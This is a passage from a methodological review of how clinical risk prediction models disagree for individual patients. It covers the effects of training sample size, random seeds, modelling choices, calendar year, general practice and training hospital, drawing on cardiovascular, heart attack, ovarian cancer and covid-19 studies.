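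To show why this could matter in a consultation, Riley and colleagues consider a general practitioner who prescribes statins to people with an estimated ten-year cardiovascular risk of at least 10%. Their classification instability index is the share of bootstrap models that place a patient on the other side of the threshold from the original model. When they applied a 10% threshold to the heart attack models, the index for the full data set was small except for patients with estimates very close to 10%. For the model built on 500 patients, some people with an estimate of 20% had a 15–20% chance of falling below the threshold, which corresponds to a flip rate of about 0.26 to 0.32. These models predict death after a heart attack and were not used to prescribe statins, so the example shows only how such a threshold behaves.

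How much a patient's estimate changes when a model is refitted on a new sample depends partly on the modelling method. Riley and Collins fitted several kinds of model to 752 GUSTO-I patients, the minimum that their sample-size formulas gave for seven predictors. With the lasso, people with an original estimate of 40% had bootstrap estimates from about 20% to 60%, and the average gap between original and bootstrap estimates across all patients was 1.9 percentage points. A random forest with the software's default settings had an average gap of 4.7 points, and a person with an original estimate of 10% could have a bootstrap estimate anywhere from 0% to 50%. Limiting each tree to three levels reduced the average gap to 1.9 points. When Riley and Collins then held back 300 of the 752 patients to correct the forest's calibration, the gap rose to 4.5 points because too few patients were left for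 either fitting the forest or correcting its calibration.

The bootstrap can't reproduce steps that the developer did by hand, such as choosing the shape of a curve by eye. A small or unrepresentative sample is also a poor substitute for the population, and Riley and colleagues warn that the bootstrap may then understate the real instability. For a large neural network, training 200 copies may take too much computation. A Bayesian model avoids the retraining because a single fit gives each patient a distribution of plausible risks, as Riley and colleagues explain in their paper on uncertainty. But it too requires data that represent the patients on whom clinicians will use the model.

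### One thousand cardiovascular models at each sample size

In *Impact of sample size on the stability of risk scores*, Pate, Emsley and colleagues (2020) could draw real new samples because they had general practice records for nearly four million people in Britain. They treated 1.87 million women as an entire population and drew 1,000 equal-sized random samples from it. They fitted a Cox model, a regression for the time until an event, to each sample, using the same nine predictors, including age, smoking, blood pressure and cholesterol. They used all 1,000 models to estimate the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease for each of 387,557 women registered with a practice in 2016.

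Pate and colleagues did this for five sample sizes. The two smallest were the minimums under two published rules. The rule of thumb of ten events per predictor requires 2,954 women, and a newer formula requires 1,434. A model fitted to all 1.87 million women gave each woman a benchmark risk. The table shows, for the median woman in each benchmark group, how many percentage points the middle 90% of her 1,000 estimates span.

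| Women in each training sample | Benchmark 4–5% | Benchmark 9–10% | Benchmark 14–15% | Benchmark 19–20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.77 | 1.60 | 2.42 | 3.22 |
| 50,000 | 1.10 | 2.29 | 3.45 | 4.61 |
| 10,000 | 2.49 | 5.23 | 7.92 | 10.59 |
| 2,954 | 4.60 | 9.61 | 14.52 | 19.39 |
| 1,434 | 6.79 | 14.41 | 21.89 | 29.21 |

With 10,000 women in each sample, the width was about half the benchmark risk, and with 1,434 it was about one and a half times the benchmark. The risk range, which covers 95%, would be slightly wider. For a woman in the 9–10% group and samples of 10,000, it would be about 6.2 points if her estimates follow a bell curve. Results for men were similar but a little more stable.

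Doctors use cardiovascular models built on samples of this size. The American Pooled Cohort Equations were developed using data from 9,098 white women and 11,240 white men, but only 2,641 African-American women and 1,647 African-American men. The Scottish ASSIGN score used data from 6,540 women and 6,757 men, whereas QRISK3 used data from about four million women and nearly as many men. The table's figures don't apply exactly to these models because their predictors and event rates differ.

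Pate and colleagues probably found less instability than an ordinary developer would face. They fixed the nine predictors in advance, whereas many developers use the data to select theirs. They also filled in missing values once, before drawing any samples, and the cholesterol ratio was missing for 62% of the women. A developer with only a small sample would have to fill in missing values from that sample, which would add further variation.

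### Whether choosing the best models narrows the spread

Selecting models by their performance in validation removed only part of the spread in a study by Pate and colleagues. They ranked the 1,000 models on 100,000 women kept out of the training samples, then measured the spread again among the best third. With samples of 10,000, the width for women with a benchmark of 9–10% fell from 5.23 points to 4.27 among the models with the highest C-statistic (the equivalent of the AUC for this kind of data) and to 4.78 among those with the best calibration. Across the four benchmark groups in the table, selecting by C-statistic reduced the width by 18–19%, and selecting by calibration reduced it by 8–9%.

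Discrimination had a weak effect because the models barely differed in it. Of the 1,000 models, 95% had C-statistics between 0.865 and 0.868, so the best third were ahead by only about 0.001 to 0.002. Few developers have 100,000 patients for validation, and without that many they could hardly have identified the best third. Pate and colleagues checked only the most basic form of calibration, which compares the average predicted risk with the overall observed frequency. A stricter check within groups of patients might have narrowed the spread more.

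Pate and colleagues also ranked the models by the average distance between their estimates and the benchmark risks. No real developer could do this, because it requires the model fitted to the whole population. The best third still had a width of 4.04 points, a reduction of 23%. A stricter cutoff, such as the best 1%, would presumably have reduced the width further.

At the smallest sample size, the C-statistics ranged from 0.802 to 0.864, so validation would have been more useful for rejecting bad models. Some of the disagreement was between better and worse models, so not all of the 1,000 were competing models in the sense used here, though nearly all were when the sample size was 10,000 women.

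Models developed from smaller samples also moved women across the 10% threshold for statins more often. Among women with a benchmark risk of 14–15%, a randomly chosen model put 26.9% below the threshold with samples of 1,434, 16.2% with samples of 2,954, 2.5% with samples of 10,000, and 0.01% with samples of 50,000. For 95% of the models from samples of 10,000, net benefit at the same threshold was between 0.021 and 0.022. A health service's choice among those models would make almost no difference to women as a group, but it could determine whether a particular woman near the threshold was offered a statin.

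### Image networks with different starting weights in one layer

Lockfisch and colleagues kept the training images the same and changed only the random seed. They used five data sets (abdominal CT scans, blood cells, breast ultrasound, retinal scans and chest X-rays), each with between 546 and 223,414 training images. For each data set they used four network designs, all already trained on everyday photographs. They replaced the last layer, which turns detected features into a diagnosis, with one whose weights were random, then trained the whole network on the medical images. They made 50 copies for each of the 20 combinations of data set and design, or 1,000 networks in total. The copies of each combination differed only in the starting weights of the last layer.

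This is a mild form of randomness, because Lockfisch and colleagues started every copy with identical weights in all the other layers and kept everything else in the training fixed. The copies would probably disagree more if a developer also changed the order of the images or trained the whole network from random weights.

Even so, the accuracy of copies of one ultrasound network differed by as much as 16 percentage points. Copies that did well on the validation images often did badly on the test images, and vice versa. For each group, Lockfisch and colleagues had used one copy to choose the learning rate, which sets how much the weights change at each training step. That copy was neither especially good nor bad.

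The two networks mentioned earlier that could be distinguished from the best copy using confidence intervals were both ConvNeXt models trained on abdominal CT. McNemar's test distinguished far more copies in this group from the best one, 41 of the other 49 on the validation images and 43 on the test images. With 8,825 test images, McNemar's test could detect small differences. The best copy had an error rate of 4.0%, compared with a group average of 4.8%.

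The claim by Lockfisch and colleagues that validation cannot identify a best model is therefore too strong for this group, where a developer could have ruled out most of the copies. But it is less clear that ruling them out would have helped future patients. The best error rate was 0.4% on the validation images and 4.0% on the test images. The test images were evidently harder or different in some way, and a copy that is slightly better on easy images may not be better on hard ones. The retinal scans had a similar gap between validation and test error.

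### How many images got conflicting diagnoses

Lockfisch and colleagues call an image unstable if the 50 copies do not all give it the same class. The share of unstable images ranged from 1.2%, for blood cells with ConvNeXt, to 50%, for breast ultrasound with EfficientNetB2. The blood cell networks were right more than 99% of the time, which limited how often they could disagree. The ultrasound networks were wrong about 11% of the time and were trained on only 546 images.

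One dissenting copy out of 50 is enough to make an image unstable, so the figure of 50% overstates how much the copies disagreed. Two randomly chosen copies of the same ultrasound network disagreed on 10.6% of the images. All of that disagreement was on the unstable half, so the average flip rate there was about 0.21, equivalent to a split of 44 copies to six. For a typical unstable image, most copies agreed, and a hospital that picked one copy at random would have had perhaps a one-in-eight chance of getting a minority diagnosis. Some images were much closer to an even split.

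Copies can also agree on a wrong answer. In every data set, all 50 copies of some designs gave certain images the same incorrect class, which was particularly noticeable for the chest X-rays. A doctor who took agreement between copies as confirmation would be most misled in these cases.

Lockfisch and colleagues used another 500 networks to test whether larger networks, which can fit the same images in more ways, disagree more. They compared EfficientNetB0, which has 5.3 million weights, with EfficientNetB4, which has 19.5 million. The larger network was 4.4 points more accurate on retinal scans and breast ultrasound, and its share of stable images was higher by 9.9 and 12.8 points respectively. Accuracy and stability hardly changed on the other three data sets.

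Lockfisch and colleagues conclude that increasing model size reduces disagreement when it improves accuracy. The two large gains fit this conclusion, but the evidence comes from only five data sets and one family of designs. On abdominal CT, accuracy rose by 0.7 points while the share of stable images fell by 0.6 points.

On breast ultrasound, 30.8% of the images changed between stable and unstable when the larger network replaced the smaller one. Since the net gain in stable images was 12.8 points, about 22% of images must have become stable and 9% unstable. Some patients' diagnoses would therefore depend on the seed with the larger network but not with the smaller one. This can help when all the smaller copies got an image wrong, because some of the larger copies may get it right, and their disagreement gives a hospital that trains several copies a reason to review the image.

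### New seeds compared with new samples

*Instability in clinical risk stratification models using deep learning* (Lopez-Martinez, Yakubovich and colleagues, 2022) was an early study of how random seeds affect models trained on patient records. The team used Stanford hospital records to predict emergency admissions within 30 days and trained each model ten times with different seeds. The AUC was stable, but the lists of highest-risk patients, whom a care manager might telephone, differed between runs. Logistic regression was generally more stable than the neural network. For admissions caused by diabetes, two runs of the neural network ranked roughly 21% of patient pairs in opposite orders, compared with about 5% for logistic regression. Predicting these admissions was the hardest of the tasks, with only 701 positive cases in about five million training and validation records.

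Miller and Blume compared the effects of new seeds and new samples, using simulated patients with five predictors, only three of which affected the outcome. They trained each type of model 100 times on a new sample each time, then 100 times on one fixed sample with a new seed each time. They conclude that for flexible networks, changing the seed causes variation comparable in size to that from resampling the training data.

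The detailed results support a weaker conclusion. The table gives risk ranges, in percentage points, for simulated patients with a true risk of 40–50%, the group in which most models varied the most.

| Model | 500 patients, new samples | 500 patients, new seeds | 5,000 patients, new samples | 5,000 patients, new seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, exact fitting | 26.0 | 0 | 8.1 | 0 |
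| Logistic regression, random fitting | 24.0 | 8.3 | 11.4 | 10.5 |
| Network with one hidden layer | 38.9 | 10.7 | 12.8 | 6.9 |
| Network with two hidden layers | 49.1 | 13.7 | 15.4 | 9.3 |

With 500 training patients, a new seed moved the networks' estimates about 28% as much as a new sample did. With 5,000, the figure was 54% for the smaller network and 60% for the larger one. A range of 9 or 14 points from the seed alone is large enough to worry a clinician, but it is much smaller than 49 points.

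The variances of independent sources of variation add up, but their spreads do not, because variance depends on the square of the spread. If each new sample for the two-layer network also came with a new seed, removing the effect of the seed would narrow the risk range from 49.1 to only about 47 points with 500 patients, and from 15.4 to about 12 points with 5,000.

Miller and Blume's explanation for the effect of seeds, that networks have so many weights that many different solutions fit the data equally well, does not apply to the logistic regression in the second row of the table. That model has only six coefficients, with a single best set of values. Its estimates vary because it was fitted by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the coefficients using small random batches of patients and may stop near the best values without reaching them. With 5,000 patients, its range from seeds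 was 10.5 points, wider than that of either network. Fitting the same model with an exact method removed this variation completely. Lopez-Martinez and colleagues also fitted their logistic regression with random batches, which may be why it was not perfectly stable.

Some of the networks' variation could have the same cause, and longer or more careful training might reduce it. The simulation also generated the outcomes with a logistic formula, which probably favours logistic regression. Where the true pattern is more complicated, a network might predict better, which could justify its extra instability.

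Near the decision threshold, which was about 53% in the simulation, changing the seed changed some recommendations as well as the risk estimates. For the two-layer network and patients with a true risk of 50–60%, the flip rate with 500 training patients was 0.40 for new samples and 0.08 for new seeds. With 5,000 training patients, the rates were 0.17 for new samples and 0.11 for new seeds, and both were close to zero for patients more than about 20 percentage points from the threshold.

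Miller and Blume also found, in the GUSTO-I data, that neural networks had wider risk ranges than logistic regression for both new samples and new seeds. The ranges were widest for high-risk patients. The threshold was only about 7%, so many of these patients would have stayed above it whichever model was used.

Fixing the seed does not always make the trained network reproducible, because small differences in how computers round numbers can grow during training. *Uncertain but Useful* (2025) examined this in FastSurfer, a neural network that analyses brain scans. Its training was at least as sensitive to these differences as FreeSurfer, the older software it is meant to replace. The variation from changing the seed was correlated with the variation from rounding, so retraining with several seeds may be a practical way to see where rounding matters.

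### The effect of larger training samples

For a regression with fixed predictors, the spread caused by sampling shrinks with the square root of the number of patients. In Pate and colleagues' study, increasing the sample from 10,000 to 100,000 women narrowed the central 90% range from 5.23 to 1.60 points, close to the expected 3.2-fold reduction. At the four million women used for QRISK3, the same rule gives a range of about a quarter of a point for a model with those nine predictors. For a health service with that many records, sampling causes little disagreement between models, at least for common kinds of patient.

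Most developers have far fewer patients, and the usual minimum sample size formulas are designed to make the averages stable. Riley and Collins simulated a case where the minimum was 385 patients. At that size, the models' calibration was fairly stable, but estimates for individual patients still varied widely. Even with 5,000 patients, the estimates for someone with a true risk of 50% varied by about 10 percentage points in either direction.

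Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *A decomposition of Fisher’s information to inform sample size*, work out how many patients a developer needs for precise individual estimates. For a model with *n* training patients, the variance of a patient's estimated risk, on the log-odds scale that logistic regression uses, is

*x* **I**<sup>−1</sup> *x*′ / *n*,

where *x* is the patient's predictor values and **I** is the average information that one training patient contributes about the model's coefficients. The variance is larger for patients with unusual combinations of values, since the training data contain few people like them.

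One example is a model that predicts foot ulcers in people with diabetes from three yes-or-no findings: loss of feeling in the foot, a missing foot pulse, and an earlier ulcer or amputation. The minimum sample for stable averages is 453 patients. At that size, a patient with an estimated risk of 49% has a 95% interval from 28% to 70%. The developer would need 9,126 patients to make the interval no wider than ten percentage points for every patient. That number is so high almost entirely because of the small group of patients with an estimated risk of 49%.

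Recruiting so many patients may be a waste. Doctors might give preventive treatment at a risk of 6%, and both 28% and 70% are well above that. The problem is with the 11.5% of patients whose only finding is loss of feeling, because their risk is 6.3%, just above the threshold. By the formula, a model trained on 453 patients would have about a 45% chance of putting them below the threshold, and one trained on 9,126 would still have about a 29% chance. Reducing that to 5% would take around 80,000 patients. These patients would benefit little, because their risk is so close to the threshold that whether to treat them is a close decision anyway.

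These calculations apply to ordinary regression. *A general sample size framework for developing or updating a predictive algorithm* (Riley, Whittle and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to any type of model by simulating thousands of copies of the model at a proposed sample size. The recommended number of patients depends on the type of model and on whether the developer wants stable averages or stable estimates for individuals.

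Adding patients reduces variation from seeds less than variation from sampling. In Miller and Blume's simulation, ten times as many patients narrowed the networks' risk ranges from sampling by a factor of about three, as the square-root rule predicts, but narrowed the ranges from seeds by a factor of only about 1.5. For the logistic regression with random fitting, the range from seeds grew from 8.3 to 10.5 points. When a developer has plenty of data, the seed may therefore be one of the main sources of disagreement between copies, and changing the fitting method may help more than recruiting more patients.

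Disagreement also depends on the difficulty of the task. Lockfisch and colleagues found that two copies of EfficientNetB2 disagreed on 4.7% of the retinal test images and only 0.6% of the blood cell images, even though the retinal training set was eight times as large.

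## Disagreement caused by modelling choices, measurement and patient population

Retrained copies of a model share all of its developer's decisions. Another team working on the same task might choose other predictors, fill in missing test results differently or train on patients from another hospital. Barreñada and colleagues use "model uncertainty" for doubt about the best way to build a model, and "applicability uncertainty" for doubt about whether its measurements and patients match those of the clinic using it. A developer can estimate the effect of sampling with the bootstrap, but a hospital usually can't see these other kinds of doubt because it has only one team's model.

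### Heart attack models with different predictors

*Equally valid models gave divergent predictions for mortality in acute myocardial infarction* (Steyerberg, Eijkemans and colleagues, 2005) compared five logistic regression models of death soon after a heart attack. Three came from earlier work and two from GUSTO-I, and the team applied all five to the 40,830 GUSTO-I patients. They sorted the predictions into risk categories and measured agreement with weighted kappa, which is 0 if two models agree no more than expected by chance and 1 if they always agree, and which penalizes large differences more than small ones. Weighted kappa was below 0.6 for most pairs of models.

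The phrase "equally valid" in the title describes the three older models better than all five. The older models had AUCs of 0.76 to 0.78, while the two more detailed GUSTO-I models reached about 0.82. The GUSTO-I models were tested on the data used to build them, which gave them an advantage. But when Steyerberg and colleagues gave the older models the same advantage by refitting their weights to the GUSTO-I patients, their AUCs rose only to 0.78 to 0.79. Most of the gap therefore seems to come from the choice of predictors.

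The older models also predicted too many deaths on average. Some of the disagreement may have come from this calibration error, which a hospital could correct by using its own data to adjust each model's intercept.

### Nineteen ways to predict cardiovascular disease

In *Consistency of variety of machine learning and statistical models*, Li, Sperrin and colleagues (2020) compared 19 prediction methods on the records of 3.66 million patients at 391 general practices in England. Twelve were machine learning methods, and the rest included QRISK3 and the older Framingham score. All except Framingham used the QRISK3 predictors, and the C-statistics were all about 0.87. Yet patients with a QRISK3 risk of 9.5–10.5% had predicted risks of 2.9–9.2% in a random forest, 2.4–7.2% in a neural network and 2.2–5.8% in a logistic regression.

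All three ranges lie below the QRISK3 figure, which points to a systematic error. Many patients leave their practice before ten years are up, so the practice has no record of whether they later became ill. This is called censoring. Suppose 1,000 people each have a ten-year risk of 10%, and half of them leave after five years, when about 5% of that half have had a heart attack or stroke. The records then contain 50 events among the 500 who stayed and 25 among the 500 who left. A model that counts everyone else as healthy will estimate the risk at 7.5%. QRISK3 avoids this error because it is a survival model, which counts each person only for the time they were under observation.

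Li and colleagues describe the models' calibration as similar, citing Brier scores of about 0.03. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. When most patients have low risks, it changes little if the model is wrong about the few with high risks. The paper's calibration plot shows that the models that ignored censoring predicted too little disease. An ordinary calibration check would have ruled those models out, so they were not competing models in the sense used here.

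This weakens the study's most striking result. Of the 223,815 patients whom QRISK3 put above a threshold of 7.5%, 57.8% would fall below it with another model, and ignoring censoring must account for many of them. But ignoring censoring can't explain why 13.6% of the 691,664 patients whom QRISK3 put at or below the threshold would rise above it with another model.

Correcting the average would not remove all of the disagreement either. The random forest gave some patients three times the risk it gave others, even though QRISK3 gave them all almost the same risk, and multiplying all the random forest's estimates by the same factor would preserve that ratio. When Li and colleagues left out the censored patients, the estimates changed in size but varied just as much. Even the same algorithm gave patients different risks when the team fitted it with different software packages, which have different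 settings.

### Calendar year, region and general practice

In *The uncertainty with using risk prediction models for individual decision making*, Pate, Emsley and colleagues (2019) kept the type of model the same and varied the information in it. They started with the predictors of QRISK2, the version doctors were using at the time, and added more in stages. For the test patients given a risk of 9–10% by the first model, the table shows the central 95% of risk estimates at each later stage.

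| Information added | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Remaining QRISK3 predictors | 8.0–13.5% | 8.4–11.8% |
| Alcohol abuse, anxiety, thickened heart muscle, frequent use of care | 7.7–16.1% | 8.3–13.8% |
| Calendar year | 4.9–15.0% | 5.5–13.2% |
| Region of England | 4.6–15.5% | 5.1–13.7% |
| Fuller estimates of missing measurements | 4.4–16.3% | 4.6–15.8% |

These ranges compare patients who had the same estimate, whereas the risk range compares different models' estimates for a single patient. They are still far wider than the conventional 95% confidence interval for the women's original estimates, about 9.1–9.9%, because that interval reflects only sampling uncertainty. The C-statistic varied only between 0.86 and 0.87 for women and between 0.84 and 0.85 for men.

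Calendar year had the largest effect. The rate of cardiovascular disease fell by about 4% a year, or a third over ten years. A model that ignores the decline estimates the average risk since 1998, which is too high for a patient seen in 2016 if the decline is real. Pate and colleagues estimated that 6.65 million people in England had a risk of at least 10% under the first model in 2016, and that 57% of them would drop below 10% under the last one.

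Nobody could have checked in 2016 which model was right for those people, because their ten-year outcomes had not happened yet. The decline might partly reflect changes in how practices used the database. It might also reflect wider use of statins, but Pate and colleagues found a steeper decline, about 6% a year, among people already taking them.

The disagreement in the last row of the table, caused by missing measurements, is simpler to remedy. If a patient's cholesterol, blood pressure or weight is missing, the QRISK calculator fills in an average for people of the same age, sex and ethnicity. A doctor can remove this source of disagreement by taking the measurement.

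Differences between general practices can also change the estimates. In *Do population-level risk prediction models that use routinely collected health data*, Li, Sperrin and colleagues (2019) compared QRISK3 with a version that gave each of 392 practices its own adjustment. The adjustment multiplies the rate of disease for everyone at the practice, and for 95% of practices it was between about 0.7 and 1.4. Across those practices, a patient with a QRISK3 risk of 10% could have an adjusted risk from 7.2% to 13.7%. In simulated data with no real differences between practices, the adjustments varied about a seventeenth as much, so chance explains little of the variation.

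The two models were almost identical on the usual measures, with C-statistics of 0.850 for QRISK3 and 0.852 for the adjusted version. Yet adjustment would move 24.4% of patients with a QRISK3 risk of 10.5–11.5% below the 10% threshold. The adjusted model's predictions were closer to the observed risk within individual practices, so a developer who checked calibration in each practice would have had a reason to prefer it.

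The adjustment is harder to interpret for an individual patient. If a practice has a high rate because its patients smoke more heavily or live in worse housing than their records show, the adjustment improves their estimates. But practices also keep records differently. Body mass index was missing for about 19% of patients at some practices and 60% at others, and poor recording of risk factors could make a practice's patients look unexpectedly ill. A woman who switched to a practice across the road would get a new risk estimate even though her health had not changed. This is the reference class problem again, because her practice is one more group she belongs to.

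### An experiment with 594 ways to build an ovarian cancer model

Barreñada and colleagues measured several sources of disagreement in one experiment. Like ADNEX, the models estimated the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant, and the threshold for surgery was again 10%. They set aside 100 patients from the university hospital in Leuven, Belgium, to test every model. Their preferred model was a logistic regression with six predictors: age, the tumour's size, its proportion of solid tissue, the blood marker CA125, whether both ovaries had tumours, and whether the tumour had small projections with blood flow.

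Barreñada and colleagues then varied this procedure in ways that another team might have chosen. They used 27 versions of logistic regression, which differed in how they treated continuous predictors, selected variables and shrank the weights. Another six models used decision trees, either as random forests or in XGBoost, which adds trees one at a time to correct earlier errors. Combining these 33 models with two definitions of tumour size, three ways of handling missing CA125 values and training data from one of three hospitals, in Leuven, Rome or Malmö, gave 594 scenarios (33 × 2 × 3 × 3). For each training sample size (400, 2,000 and 10,000 patients), they fitted a model to 100 random samples in every scenario, which gave each test patient 59,400 estimates.

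When only the sample varied, more training data removed most of the disagreement. The mean risk range for the preferred model fell from 22 percentage points with 400 training patients to 10 points with 2,000 and 4 points with 10,000. The share of models that contradicted the majority decision about surgery fell from an average of 6% per patient to 1%.

When everything varied, more training data made little difference. The mean risk range fell from 46 points with 400 training patients to 39 points with 10,000, and the average share of models that differed from the majority fell from 12% to 11%. This share can be at most 50%, when the models are evenly split. An average of 11% corresponds to an average flip rate between 0.11 and 0.20, depending on how the disagreement is spread across patients. For at least one patient, the central 95% of estimates covered almost the entire scale from 0 to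 1.

A larger sample brings each model's predictions closer to those its method would give with unlimited data, but those predictions can differ between methods. Suppose one team models age as a smooth curve and another records only whether a patient is older than the median. More patients would let both teams estimate their weights more precisely, but the second team's model would still give a woman of 55 and a woman of 85 the same risk if both are older than the median and their other predictors match.

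### How many of the ovarian cancer models were equals

The experiment shows how much estimates can vary across the models that researchers might build. This covers more than disagreement between competing models, because some of the 59,400 models were clearly worse than others. With 10,000 training patients, the models' AUCs ranged from 0.83 to 0.98. Some models also had negative relative utility, which means that a hospital would do better with a simple default, such as operating on everyone, than with the model.

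Several of the scenarios used methods that statisticians advise against, such as splitting a continuous predictor at its median. Barreñada and colleagues included these methods because reviews often find them in published models. This is a good reason if the aim is to describe current practice, but a careful developer could have excluded models built this way before looking at any results.

CA125 was missing for 26 of the 100 test patients. One method filled in missing CA125 values with the median for patients with the same outcome, which a clinic cannot do because it doesn't know the outcome when it needs the prediction. AUCs above 0.95 appeared only when the handling of the data varied, which suggests that this method gave some models information about the outcome.

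The supplement to the study also gives results for each source of variation separately. The table shows them for 10,000 training patients.

| What varied | Mean risk range (points) | Models against the majority | Lowest and highest AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training sample only | 4 | 1% | 0.92–0.93 |
| 27 versions of logistic regression | 11 | 4% | 0.89–0.93 |
| All 33 modelling choices | 18 | 5% | 0.84–0.95 |
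| Tumour size and missing data (logistic regression) | 9 | 4% | 0.92–0.96 |
| Hospital (logistic regression) | 11 | 8% | 0.92–0.93 |
| Everything | 39 | 11% | 0.83–0.98 |

The 27 logistic regressions are the best guide to how much competing models would disagree, because they used the same patients and measurements and all had positive relative utility. Their AUCs went as low as 0.89. With 100 test patients, however, an AUC of 0.92 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.86 to 0.98, so a developer could hardly have rejected a model for scoring 0.89. The range of predicted risks for each patient averaged 11 points, nearly three times the range from sampling alone, and was 44 points for one patient. Twelve of the 27 models divided continuous predictors into two or four categories, and leaving those models out would probably narrow the range further.

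The choice of training hospital affected decisions more than any other single source of disagreement, even though it hardly affected the AUC. About 37% of the tumours in the Leuven training data were malignant, compared with 23% in Malmö and 50% in Rome, so models trained in different hospitals start from different average risks. A hospital with enough local data could correct for this by recalibrating. The results for the 100 test patients could not have shown which model suited Leuven best, because 49 of them had cancer, which is closer to the proportion in Rome than to that among the other Leuven patients.

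The two larger training samples were synthetic. Barreñada and colleagues had about 1,000 real patients from each hospital and used software to generate 100,000 synthetic ones with similar characteristics. With 400 patients, the mean risk range across all sources was 46 points for both real and synthetic data, which is reassuring, but there is no such check for 10,000 patients. Synthetic patients also add no new information about ovarian cancer, so the experiment may not show exactly how 10,000 real patients would have changed the models. The conclusion that different recipes continue to disagree does not depend on this, since it follows from how the models work.

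The experiment probably understates the disagreement for two reasons. First, all 594 scenarios used the same six predictors, although the choice of predictors was a major difference between the heart attack models. Second, the 4-point range from sampling applies only to the preferred logistic regression. With 10,000 patients, the range was 17 points for a random forest and 14 points for XGBoost.

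### Popular algorithms and the scores used to tune them

Developers often try several standard algorithms on the same data. Magalhães and Chiavegatto Filho (2026), in *Predictive divergence in machine learning models for clinical mortality risk*, trained five to predict death in hospital from covid-19. They used data from 4,377 patients at five Brazilian hospitals in 2020, with 22 predictors including age, vital signs and blood tests. All five models had an AUC of 0.85 or 0.86 on the 30% of patients held back for testing.

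All five algorithms correctly predicted whether the patient would die for 66.5% of the test patients, and all five were wrong for 11.5%. For the remaining 22%, or nearly 300 people, at least one algorithm was right and at least one was wrong. The choice of algorithm could therefore have changed the predicted outcome for about one patient in five, although for many of them only one algorithm may have differed from the rest.

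Magalhães and Chiavegatto Filho put more weight on the correlation between the predicted probabilities. Its square, R², ranged from 0.56 to 0.80 across pairs of algorithms. An R² of 1 would mean that one model's predictions were an exact linear function of the other's. But R² also falls when two models spread their predictions differently between 0 and 1. The random forest gave many intermediate probabilities, while LightGBM, another method that builds trees in sequence, gave many close to 0 or 1. Two such models could rank every patient in the same order and still have an R² well below 1.

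The training method also makes the probabilities harder to interpret. About 28% of the patients died, but the team duplicated records of deaths in the training data until deaths and survivals were equally common. This tends to make the estimated risks of death higher than the actual death rates, though it has little effect on the AUC.

Even with a single algorithm, developers must choose settings such as how deep a decision tree may grow. They usually try many combinations and keep the one with the best validation score. *Loss function influence on hyperparameter optimization for observational healthcare prediction models* (Vereijken, Reps and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when only the choice of score changes. The study used 15 scores to tune four algorithms on Dutch general practice records for three tasks: predicting dementia, lung cancer, and colorectal cancer in people with anaemia.

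Gradient boosting models built from the same data gave one patient estimated risks of colorectal cancer ranging from 1.5% to 51%. The model tuned for AUC often did not have the highest AUC on the test set. So a developer who reports having "optimized the AUC" has not shown that tuning for another score would have produced a worse model.

Some of the 15 scores are poor choices for tuning, though. Only 0.6% of the patients in the lung cancer task developed the disease, so a model that flags nobody is 99.4% accurate, and perfect sensitivity only requires flagging everybody. Vereijken and colleagues advise against tuning on either score alone. With AdaBoost, one of the four algorithms, the three models with the best discrimination had the worst calibration, and the others discriminated at least 10% less well. A comparison limited to the AUC, the Brier score and log loss, which penalizes confident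 mistakes heavily, would show more fairly how much competing models disagree.

Differences in risk also did not always change a patient's classification. Most models classified more than 70% of patients the same way as the model tuned for the AUC. Vereijken and colleagues calculate from this that about 13,000 of 43,342 people in the lung cancer task were classified differently, but that number is 30% of the test set, which is closer to an upper limit for most of the comparisons than to a count. Two decision trees gave noticeably different risks, with an R² of 0.78, yet classified every patient the same way.

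### Whether some groups of patients face more disagreement

If competing models disagreed mainly about older patients, or about one ethnic group, the choice between them would affect those patients more than others. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity*, by Enock Adu Bonsu, looks for such groups in intensive care by comparing the AUCs of a random forest and a logistic regression, both trained to predict death in hospital, across 158 groups defined by age, sex, ethnicity, diagnosis and other illnesses.

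Adu Bonsu decided in advance to treat models as near-equals if their AUCs were within 0.02 of the best. The main comparison, between the random forest (0.802) and logistic regression (0.753), did not meet this criterion, as Adu Bonsu acknowledges. Of the three other models in the study, only gradient-boosted trees (0.791) were within 0.02 of the random forest, and the paper gives no separate results for that pair.

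In nine of the 158 groups, the gap between the two main models was clearly larger than 0.05. Eight of the nine consisted of patients admitted with heart problems, but only the group of all 3,386 cardiac patients was large enough for a reliable result. The random forest seems to have been better for these patients. Of the tenth it rated most at risk, 54% died, compared with 40% of the tenth rated most at risk by the logistic regression.

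The remaining finding is about a better and a worse model. Their AUCs differed by 0.049 across all patients and by more among cardiac patients, which gives a hospital a further reason to choose the random forest. This does not show that equally accurate models disagree more about cardiac patients than about others. A difference in AUC is also a poor measure of disagreement, since models with the same AUC can still conflict about many patients.

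Smaller groups are even harder to judge. Adu Bonsu's procedure falsely detected a difference between the models in 61% of simulations with groups of 25 patients. Adu Bonsu's index of vulnerability, which combines the AUC gap with the death rate, also varied about twelvefold between hospitals, but some had as few as 50 test patients, so chance could explain much of the variation.

Magalhães and Chiavegatto Filho sorted the covid-19 patients into five clusters with similar blood results and vital signs to look for differences between groups. In a cluster with few white blood cells, TabPFN, a neural network pretrained for tables of data, had an AUC of 0.75, while the other four algorithms had AUCs near 0.85. But the cluster sizes add up to 4,384, more than the whole study population, and about half of these records are deaths, so the clusters evidently include the duplicated records. Copies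 of the same patient's record could then appear in both the training and test data, which would favour algorithms that memorize individual patients.

There is better evidence that disagreement varies with risk. In the comparison of 19 cardiovascular methods, the estimates differed most for patients with the highest QRISK3 risks and were fairly consistent for those with low risks. Pate and colleagues found the same pattern. Final estimates spanned about 12 percentage points for women with an initial estimate of 9–10%, and about 25 points for women with an initial estimate of 19–20%. Older people have higher cardiovascular risks, so their estimates will tend to differ more in percentage points. Whether they also receive more conflicting recommendations depends on how many have risks close to the decision threshold.

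## When a different risk estimate means a different treatment

Two risk estimates for the same patient lead to different care only if they fall on opposite sides of the threshold at which her doctor would treat her. That threshold depends on how bad it is to treat a patient who doesn't need treatment and how bad it is to leave one who does untreated.

### Thresholds and net benefit

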